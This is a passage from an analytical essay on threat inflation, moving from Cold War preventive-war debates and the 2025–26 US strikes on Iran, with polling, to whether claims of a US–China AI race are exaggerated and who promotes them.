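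NSC-68 had already rejected a preventive attack that April. It argued that bombing probably would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, although the public would rally once the war had begun. So the officials who worked hardest to alarm the government in 1950 did not think public refusal was the main obstacle to a preventive attack.

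Eisenhower came closer to the idea of preventive war in private. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of an endless arms race became unbearable, Americans might have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The following June he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. By August 1954 he was telling reporters that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and that winter his government's basic security policy ruled it out. Both presidents made the decision themselves, so we don't know how the public would have responded to a president who wanted war.

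### China, 1963–64

Ten years later President John F. Kennedy showed the strongest interest in an attack. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the discussions from declassified papers. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to take "some form of action".

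In July 1963 the intelligence agencies estimated that a first bomb would not lead China to adopt a general policy of military aggression or to take significantly greater military risks, though China would probably become more assertive. (A State Department official objected in a footnote that these two conclusions seemed to contradict each other.) Kennedy's fears went well beyond what his analysts expected. He expressed most of these fears in private, where they could influence policy but not public opinion.

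Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs in February 1963 how the United States might coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban. LeMay, as acting chairman, replied in April with options ranging from propaganda and blockades to air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But he called overt force "unrealistic", because China might break any promise it made under pressure, and an American attack could bring retaliation and a wider war. He added that Soviet cooperation would make force much more promising.

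So in July Kennedy told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would either act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and remarked that countries without nuclear weapons were the ones that shouted loudest. The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy had a specific military plan in mind when he wrote of "action". But Burr and Richelson show that on July 31 an assistant secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese facilities, which makes a military option more likely. In September Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether anyone could really fly 300 to 500 men to such distant sites without the Chinese shooting down their aircraft.

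Nobody on the civilian side had yet analysed the idea in detail. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, did so in two sets of studies. In the first, he argued that China could not use a small arsenal aggressively, because American forces could destroy its weapons while China could not reach the United States. In the second, finished in April 1964, he compared four methods of attack:

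| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| American air strikes | Too many flights needed to destroy the targets completely |
| Taiwanese air strikes | Taiwan lacked the means, and the United States could not hide its help |
| Agents already in China | There were none available |
| A 100-man sabotage team from Taiwan | Great damage, but not complete destruction |

Even a successful attack would only have bought time, perhaps four or five years, and China would probably have rebuilt underground. The United States might also have missed some of the targets. Johnson had more reason to worry about this than he knew. American analysts assumed the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would make it. Johnson thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou might never be finished, but it had already begun to produce the uranium for the bomb. A raid on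 Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

On September 15, 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test its bomb would be better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. They left open a strike if China went to war or if the Soviet Union would help, but the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest. China tested the bomb on October 16.

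The threat assessment changed some minds inside the government. After reading Robert Johnson's first study, a member of the White House staff wrote that there was now less incentive to attack. But Bundy was not convinced, and complained that a later summary "defused the issue too much". Other factors probably mattered at least as much, including the Soviet refusal, the president's fear of a wider war, and the election, in which he was running as the candidate of peace.

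Very little was said in public to advocate a strike on China's nuclear programme. Kennedy spoke of a "menacing situation" at a press conference on August 1, 1963, and said he would like to take steps to lessen the prospect of a nuclear China. That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that destroying the Chinese programme would be technically easy. A year later a senior official suggested that the secretary of state hint at preventive action in a speech, and Robert Johnson argued against it. Burr and Richelson cite no polls on whether Americans would have supported a strike.

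The US government mostly tried to play down China's bomb. Two weeks before the first test, the State Department announced that one might be near and stressed that China was a long way from being able to deliver a weapon. President Johnson repeated the message on the day of the explosion. The test fits the definition of a triggering event as well as Sputnik does, yet the reaction in most of the world was restrained. Eisenhower had failed to calm Americans about Sputnik, but Johnson had an easier task because the announcement had removed the surprise and the Chinese test did not suggest that the United States had fallen behind.

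### What elite agreement changes

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the standard account of how voters take cues from politicians. In his model, people receive political messages if they pay attention, accept those that fit their existing outlook, and base their answers to pollsters on whatever comes to mind at the time. Party labels help them judge which messages fit.

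When leaders of both parties back a war, attentive people on both sides hear the same message, and support rises with attention. When the leaders disagree, attentive people split along party lines. Suppose that 45 of 100 voters belong to the president's party, 45 to the opposition and 10 to neither, and that four in five party supporters follow their own leaders. If both parties' leaders back a war, 72 party supporters favour it. If the opposition's leaders come out against it, the number falls to 45, with 36 from the president's party and 9 from the opposition, even though no one has learned anything new about the enemy.

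Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) applies this approach to conflicts from the Second World War to Iraq. Before Pearl Harbor, well-informed supporters and opponents of Roosevelt disagreed about how far to help the Allies. The gap narrowed after the attack, when leaders of both parties backed the war. In Berinsky's reading, a shock raises support for war partly by uniting politicians. He also found that telling Americans the true number of deaths in Iraq did little to change their support for that war. But voters can turn against a war without opposition leaders speaking out. Many Democratic voters did so over Iraq while their leaders said little, apparently because these voters distrusted Bush and took his support for the war as a reason to oppose it. This limits how much support a president can gain by silencing his critics.

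Leaders also need an audience that is ready for their argument. Jon Western, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in 2013, uses Zaller's model to explain why Americans accepted the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. He argues that officials can't create a case for war from nothing. In Vietnam, they drew on ten years of warnings that one country after another would fall to communism. In the case of Iraq, a majority of Americans already supported using ground troops, if necessary, to remove Saddam Hussein by 1998. On this account, talk can shift public opinion a great deal without a shock, but slowly. In all three of Western's cases, though, an event came between the years of warnings and the war: the invasion of South Korea, the Gulf of Tonkin incident and September 11.

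Ronald Krebs, who attributes the outcome of the Iraq debate mainly to September 11, offers a more general theory in *Narrative and the Making of US National Security* (2015). He distinguishes settled periods, when most politicians share a basic story about the country and its enemies, from unsettled ones, when several stories compete. In an unsettled period, a president can establish a new story if he tells one with heroes, enemies and a purpose instead of arguing over costs and benefits. In a settled period, he does better to argue within the story people already accept. A crisis can unsettle a country, but the theory does not require a single dramatic event. Its weakness is that unsettled periods are much easier to identify afterwards than at the time. Matthews told a story in 1950, but it cast Americans as the aggressors and differed from the president's.

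Survey experiments can separate some of these influences, because researchers randomly assign what each respondent reads. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and asked about 760 British and 1,270 American adults whether they would support an attack on its nuclear facilities. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not.

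| Support for a strike (%) | Not a democracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34 | 21 |
| United States | 53 | 42 |

About half of the Americans surveyed supported a strike on an undemocratic country, although nobody had attacked anyone in the scenario. A campaign for preventive war might therefore begin with some public support. But the respondents heard no arguments from politicians on either side, and they knew their answers would not lead to war.

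In another set of experiments, with nearly 12,000 interviews, James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp told some people what senior military leaders thought of a proposed intervention. The leaders' opposition reduced support more than their approval raised it. If this holds outside surveys, a few credible opponents can hurt a campaign for war more than the same number of supporters can help it. Neither study comes close to reproducing the months of speeches, leaks and news coverage in a real campaign.

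### Iran: war without majority support

Whether elites can win support for war matters less if a president can go to war without persuading the public, as Donald Trump did twice in 2025 and 2026.

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and on June 22 American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites. The Israeli campaign gave Trump an opportunity to strike, but Iran had not attacked the United States. In March, his director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When reporters reminded him of this in June, he said she was wrong.

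On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Reuters' *Iran says US peace contacts continue as Qatar talks end* (2026) describes the war as "launched suddenly". The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Iranian negotiators were still holding talks on the nuclear programme. The White House said Iran posed an "imminent and direct threat". If Iran did not, the attack fits the definition of preventive war.

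The table compares polls from both years. The March 2026 polls come from NPR's *Poll* (2026), the Los Angeles Times' *What Americans think about the war in Iran, according to recent polls* (2026) and The American Conservative's *Poll*.

| Date | Pollster | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 18, 2025, before the American strikes | Washington Post | 25 | 45 |
| June 22–23, 2025, after them | CNN | 44 | 56 |
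| March 2026 | Marist | 44 | 56 |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac (registered voters) | 40 | 53 |
| March 2026 | Fox News (registered voters) | 50 | 50 |
| March 2026 | YouGov | 31 | 43 |

The apparent jump in support in June 2025 is partly due to differences between the polls' questions. In the first poll 30 per cent were unsure, while CNN's figures include no undecided respondents. Among people with an opinion, support before the strikes was 36 per cent, so the like-for-like rise was closer to 8 points than to 19. Some people probably did start supporting the strikes once the president had acted, but not enough to make a majority.

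Opinion in March 2026 followed party lines, as Zaller and Berinsky would expect. In the Marist poll, 84 per cent of Republicans supported the military action, while 86 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of independents opposed it. The war brought no lasting surge of support. Approval in Reuters/Ipsos polls stayed below 40 per cent from the first day, and The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* contrasts this with the opening months of other recent conflicts.

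Many Americans saw Iran as a threat but did not support going to war with it. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten voters called Iran a real national security threat, but only half approved of the military action. Quinnipiac found that 55 per cent did not believe Iran had posed an imminent military threat. Kreps noted a willingness to use force against a nuclear Iran in polls from 2009 and 2010, and Western's article reports that it still stood at nearly six in ten in 2013. Years of warnings had made force acceptable in principle, but they did not produce majority support for this war. The comparison is loose because the earlier questions were hypothetical.

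Iran is a poor test of persuasion, because the administration hardly made a sustained case and, as NPR notes, gave varied justifications for the attack. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in July 2026, five months into the war, 69 per cent of Americans, including four in ten Republicans, said that Trump had still not clearly explained its goals, according to *Only 1 in 3 Americans supports war against Iran* (2026) by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. But the attack is good evidence that a president does not need majority support to start a war. Congress did not stop him, and as the 60-day legal limit on unauthorised military action approached, the defence secretary claimed that a ceasefire had paused the countdown, according to SAN's *New poll shows most Americans view war in Iran as a mistake*.

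Public opposition may have influenced how Trump fought the war more than whether he started it. About three-quarters of voters in the Quinnipiac poll opposed sending ground troops. On July 27, when only a third of Americans supported the war and its official cost had reached $37.5 billion, he paused the strikes to give negotiations another chance. In the autumn he repeatedly promised that there would be no new attack before the November midterm elections. He also had diplomatic and economic reasons for these decisions, since Qatar was trying to mediate and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz.

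The Republicans then lost both houses of Congress. Vice President JD Vance named the war as one reason, and Trump agreed that voters had not liked it but said he would do the same again, according to the Slovene news report *Trump umirja retoriko do Irana, a dogovor ostaja negotov*. A president's party usually loses seats at midterms, so the war may not explain most of the defeat. Within days, Trump called new strikes "highly unlikely" if the talks made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). But the United States kept up its blockade of Iranian ports, and as of November 10 there was no agreement.

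Force had not settled the original problem either. Several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium were reportedly still hidden in Iran. Robert Johnson had similarly warned in 1964 that military action could miss targets and achieve only a delay.

Trump could ignore the majority partly because of the kind of war he chose. Volunteers fought it, mostly from the air, and 13 American service members had died by early May. Most voters felt it mainly through the price of petrol. A preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1950 would have required conscripts, enormous funding from Congress, and perhaps years of fighting in Europe. No president could have sustained that for long with the support of a third of the country.

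## Is the threat in the AI race with China exaggerated?

Beating China to advanced AI could ask more of most Americans than the war with Iran did, including years of heavy investment, limits on trade and perhaps looser safety rules, so its advocates have more need to persuade people. Trump's own version of the argument is short. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The fuller version combines four claims:

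1. Chinese AI systems are close behind American ones.
2. The Chinese government is making a concerted effort to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.
3. Whichever country gets there first will gain lasting dominance.
4. Slower or more regulated development in the United States would hand China the lead.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them varies a good deal in quality.

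### How close are Chinese systems?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into a single index of capability. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have taken seven months on average to match the leader's score.

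In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported a gap of only four months, but it was between open-weight and closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Chinese firms make many of the best open-weight models, so the comparison is a fair proxy for China against the United States, but it would miss a strong Chinese model that its developer kept closed.

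| What is compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models, general index, since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, general index, early 2026 | 4 |
| Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Two Chinese models, cyber tasks only, July 2026 | 4–7 |

(The furniture test is also Epoch AI's. The cyber estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and can't be extended to other kinds of work.)

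These figures may understate the gap. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones that developers have not seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host Chinese models for these tests may run them badly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also uses some private tests, which can make the gap look wider than it does on Epoch's index. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objects that both organisations test coding in a simple setup, without the software tools that the models are trained to use.

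The strongest recent evidence that China is catching up is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose which results to publish, so an independent index is more informative. A day after its release, Kimi K3 ranked third on one, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its business.

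Chinese systems are only months behind, but that doesn't mean they are about to overtake. Some of the catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A laboratory that relies on distillation can follow closely, but once it catches up it has no stronger model to copy.

### What is Beijing trying to build?

A national effort to reach AGI would probably need an enormous number of chips. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article reposted by QOSHE, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl estimates that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the analyst Chris McGuire says that total computing power matters most, and that a country can make up for worse chips by using more of them, but only to a point.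 If a Chinese chip does a quarter of the work of an American one, a laboratory needs four times as many, along with the electricity to run them and the equipment to connect them.

The gap in private investment is also large. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison makes China look weaker than it is, because Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. The biggest figure on the Chinese side is a plan to invest a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the Chinese government, citing an announcement by the Bank of China. The plan covers two whole industries, and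 nothing in the paper ties it to AGI.

Some American claims about Chinese spending are hard to reconcile with these figures. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That claim is almost certainly wrong if it refers to total spending. He may have meant only government or military spending, which is difficult to check.

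Chinese policy documents mostly emphasize using AI throughout the economy. The government first alarmed many Americans in 2017, when it set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But its most comprehensive recent blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its priorities are to spread AI through industry, support growth and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does commit the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but it shows that AGI is on the government's agenda.

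Chinese officials who mention AGI may mean something much more ordinary than a machine that outthinks people, because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries compete over such technologies, but getting one first doesn't win the competition.

Many Chinese experts also doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, two prominent computer scientists, think that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Both still care about the goal, and Zhu runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that their companies are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective.

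### The call for a Manhattan Project

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes the recommendation as a sign that the idea was gaining influence, but adds that the idea had not yet changed military or industrial policy much.

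To justify the programme as a reply to a Chinese one, the Commission would need evidence of a state project, not just of Chinese companies' ambitions or good test scores. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025, the year after the Commission's report, two researchers who examined Chinese policy in The Wire China found no signs of major investment in such a project.

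The recommendation could still make sense without a Chinese project. If AGI brings lasting dominance, being first is very valuable whoever the rivals are and however hard they are trying. But then the case for the programme depends much more on the claim about dominance than on the Chinese threat.

### Is the race an American construction?

One of those two researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, has made the most developed case against the race claim. In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he writes that the story of a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he argues that Chinese leaders aren't trying to win this one and that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese victory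 to justify what they want from the government.

In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke concede that rivalry over AI is inevitable for now and that Chinese governance has faults, but they argue that American politicians underestimate the room for cooperation on safety. As evidence, they cite China's work on a general AI law since 2023, its launch of a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes in February 2025, and its calls for shared technical standards.

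Much of the case against the race comes from a small group of people. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article is also his co-author on a paper about the race narrative, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work to argue that China is not obviously racing. Several articles that agree may therefore contain less independent research than they seem to, though this doesn't make the evidence wrong.

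One reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a race doesn't require a state project. The United States has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, and its companies are plainly racing. If Alibaba or Moonshot reached AGI first, the Chinese government could presumably take control of it, whatever its five-year plan said. I think this is a serious objection to the claim that no race exists, though it doesn't show that Beijing is organising one. Chinese companies would also have to win with about a seventh of the computing power available to American firms.

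Another reply is that China's plans could change or be secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Chinese authorities have told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they might reveal secrets. Such a warning shows that officials consider the technology sensitive, but they could think so without wanting AGI. If China does start a national project, it will be hard to tell whether the American warnings were right or helped bring it about. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

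One can also care about the lead without believing the race has a finish line. In *AI Race*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. In a definite race, such as a marathon, only the order at the finish matters. In an indefinite race, such as the naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914, a country that falls behind can recover, but it is vulnerable in the meantime. They fear that if China moved ahead even briefly, Xi Jinping might see a closing window of opportunity to attack Taiwan.

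This argument doesn't depend on AGI, a secret programme or permanent dominance, but it also counts against the policy they recommend. They cite Japan, whose leaders attacked in 1941 because they expected their position to get worse. A Chinese leader who saw the American lead in AI growing every year might reason the same way. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), also treats the superpower race as real, yet concludes that the two countries need arms control.

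### Would the first to arrive dominate?

Amadori and colleagues call the belief in lasting dominance the "dominance doctrine" and break it into three steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, which turns a small lead into an insurmountable one. Second, the leader uses its systems to develop new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks. Third, it disarms its rivals with little loss to itself, or threatens to, and stops their AI programmes.

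The first step could work like this. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and both double the ability of their systems every six months. The American systems are then twice as good. Now suppose the American laboratory automates its research and begins doubling every month. When the Chinese laboratory reaches the same threshold six months later, the American systems have doubled six times and are 64 times as good. If the Chinese systems then also double every month, the ratio stays at 64, even though the lead is still only six months. This is why Aschenbrenner could write that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

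The example depends on the faster doubling, which nobody has observed. But in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. Rendall and his co-authors also think that using AI to write code for new AI systems may be an early stage of this acceleration.

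The later steps are more doubtful. A state with systems 64 times as good at research would still have to build weapons and find submarines. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Spies could also steal the leader's work. A commentator at the Lowy Institute expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Kahl thinks the two countries may lead in different areas, with America ahead in the most advanced models and China in cheap systems, robots and factories.

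Not all critics of racing reject the doctrine of decisive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that at some point the leader could turn its advantage into a lasting one. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in decisive advantage has good reason to avoid a race. If Chinese leaders expected an American victory to leave their country helpless, they would have a strong motive to attack before it happened. A rushed laboratory might also lose control of its system, and then neither country would win.

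Policymakers have not always been clear about what they fear. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo describes how American officials came to worry that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". Officials can reasonably prepare for the possibility of Chinese dominance, but they have much less reason to present it as fact.

### Would regulation hand China the lead?

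Whether the threat is exaggerated depends on how much a particular rule would slow American developers. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, the average lead on Epoch's index. A law requiring safety tests that delay each release by two months would leave it five months ahead. The delay wouldn't accumulate as long as researchers could work on the next model while testers examined the last one.

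A permanent slowdown is more serious. If American progress slowed by a fifth while Chinese progress kept its pace, a seven-month lead would last 35 months and a four-month lead would last 20. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because Chinese laboratories that learn from American models or depend on American chips would also slow somewhat.

American politicians and executives apply the argument to both broad and narrow rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how arms race language has led to a "deregulation sacrifice" in domestic policy. Altman took a more moderate position at a Senate hearing in May 2025, asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), OpenAI has also cited the race in opposing rules on the use of copyrighted material. Losing access to a large share of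 the world's books and journalism could be a handicap in training models, but showing that the United States would lose its lead as a result would require evidence about the size of that handicap.

Chinese developers are also regulated. They have to censor politically sensitive topics, and the government has been preparing broader legislation. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip. If the administration believed a few months' delay would be disastrous, it should have been very reluctant to let China buy computing power, the resource China lacks most.

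### Applying the four signs

Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation give a different result for each claim.

| Claim | Within the plausible range? | Sign of inflation to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese systems are close behind | Yes, if "close" means months | Double standards over whose test results to trust |
| Beijing is making a concerted effort to reach AGI first | No, on the evidence up to mid-2026 | Circular logic |
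| The first to arrive gains lasting dominance | Yes as a possibility, no as a certainty | Worst-case assumptions at every step |
| Regulation would hand China the lead | Only for a large and lasting slowdown | Worst-case assumptions about every rule |

Judgments about Chinese intentions are the most prone to circular reasoning. An American who is sure that AGI will decide the future may infer that Chinese leaders must be racing to build it, then treat that supposed race as proof that AGI will be decisive. The first inference is also mirror-imaging, the fault Team B found in the CIA, because it assumes that officials in Beijing think about AI the way people in San Francisco do. Someone who takes Alibaba's talk of AGI as a guide to national policy but dismisses the AI+ Initiative as a cover story is applying a double standard, having decided in advance which Chinese statements to believe.

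The worst-case sign also applies to the four claims combined. Suppose an expert puts the chance that Chinese systems are close behind at 80 per cent and gives each of the other three claims 30 per cent. If the claims were unrelated, the chance that all four were true would be about 2 per cent. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because Chinese leaders would have more reason to pursue AGI if it did bring dominance. Even a 2 per cent chance of permanent subjection might justify expensive precautions, but it doesn't justify presenting all four claims as settled.

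### Is it another missile gap?

In a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl compared the AI race with the missile gap. The retired American general Jack Shanahan has drawn the same analogy. Belfield and Ruhl write that able and sincere experts thought they were losing a race, sped up unnecessarily, and later regretted it. They make a similar point about the Manhattan Project. Its scientists feared a German atomic bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to go ahead, given how little they knew. The project is still an awkward model for the Commission, because Germany had already given up the race.

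The closest parallel with the missile gap is that people confuse what a rival can do with what it plans to do. Chinese laboratories have built excellent models, and some Americans have wrongly concluded that the state must be directing those laboratories towards AGI. Analysts made a similar mistake when they saw that the Soviet Union had a working ICBM and forecast that it would have hundreds.

The analogy is weaker on capability. Believers in the missile gap wrongly thought the Soviet Union was ahead, whereas most versions of the AI race claim correctly place China a short distance behind. The evidence is also far better than it was in 1960, when no American could examine a Soviet missile. Anyone with enough hardware can download the Chinese model Kimi K3 and test it. Belfield and Ruhl worried that software would be harder to verify than older weapons, and cited the AI expert Missy Cummings's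 warning that a country could easily fake progress. That is still a good reason to distrust a developer's own scores or a demonstration of an unreleased system, but it is much less of a problem for models that outsiders can download.

Public tests can't reveal a model that a laboratory hasn't released, or what the Politburo intends to do next year. A well-placed spy might discover China's plans, but couldn't establish whether AGI would bring lasting dominance, because nobody has built AGI.

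The CIA's Roland Inlow asked what else would have to exist if a suspected Soviet missile programme were real. Outsiders can still ask the same question about a Chinese crash programme for AGI, which would probably require the government to pool scarce chips from competing firms. According to Transformer, the government had made no concerted move to do so by the spring of 2026. That makes a very large secret project unlikely, although observers could easily have missed a small one inside a single well-supplied laboratory.

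## What support has the AI race claim won so far?

American governments of both parties have acted on the AI race claim without waiting for evidence of a Chinese crash programme. They have restricted chip exports, awarded military contracts, and promised developers faster permits and fewer rules, usually citing the need to stay ahead of China. It is harder to tell whether the claim caused these policies, because most of them also had other supporters and justifications.

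### Who promotes the claim

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report, in 2021, the commission said that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It wanted more federal money for research, a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

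Companies have since used the claim to support their own requests. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a line quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, at least one for every policy OpenAI proposed. The table lists what the claim's main promoters want and draws mainly on Transformer's account.

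| Promoter | What it wants | How China enters the argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI | China will overtake America without them |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could surpass America if it builds powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | America wins by spreading its technology |
| Scale AI and Palantir | Military contracts | The country that puts AI into its armed forces fastest wins |
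| Andreessen Horowitz (an investment firm) and a Meta-funded campaign group | Fewer state rules on AI | State rules would let China take the lead |

Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies on chips, although both say they want America to win. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to deny China the computing power it lacks. Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, thought Chinese developers who couldn't buy American chips would build their own. Amodei and Sacks also disagreed about what winning means. Amodei worries about who builds very powerful AI first, while Sacks wanted the world to run on "the American technology stack". A president who accepts that America must win still has to choose between these policies, so the claim alone can't explain his choice.

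All of these companies stand to gain from the policies they recommend, which is a good reason to check their evidence but doesn't show that they are wrong. Chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but Amodei may still be right about what those competitors would do with more chips. Soon after publishing his warning about China, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests in chips and data centres, perhaps because he believed the warning. Critics of the claim have financial ties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research groups that Transformer says shaped President Biden's chip policy.

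### What the promoters have obtained

Promoters of the AI race claim have obtained measures ranging from added spending, the lowest of the four levels of action, to export controls, at the third level.

| Measure | Date | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon requests for AI rise from about $800 million to $1.8 billion | 2021–24 | Added spending |
| Pentagon contracts for Scale AI ($249 million) and Anthropic ($200 million) | 2022 and 2025 | Added spending |
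| Refusal to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI | February 2025 | Defeat of an agreement, though a non-binding one |
| Controls on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China | October 2022 | Economic controls |
| Licences for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms | November 2026 | Economic controls |
| None | | Preventive war |

The October 2022 controls are the promoters' biggest success, and they came a month before the release of ChatGPT, when few voters had heard of AGI. Transformer, citing a report by WIRED, traces them to a few officials who had worked together before, one of whom had also worked for Schmidt's commission. Three weeks before the controls appeared, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as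 possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Schmidt had founded SCSP to continue the commission's work. No Chinese attack or technical feat prompted the controls, although China had held large military exercises around Taiwan that August. A small group seems to have won a costly break with existing trade policy without a shock and with almost no public campaign.

Chip export controls were easier to adopt than rearmament was in 1950, because the executive branch could impose them without a vote in Congress and the burden fell on chip companies rather than on taxpayers or conscripts. The government justified the controls largely by the military uses of advanced computing. Officials could accept that argument without believing that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, since believing that a lead was worth having was probably enough.

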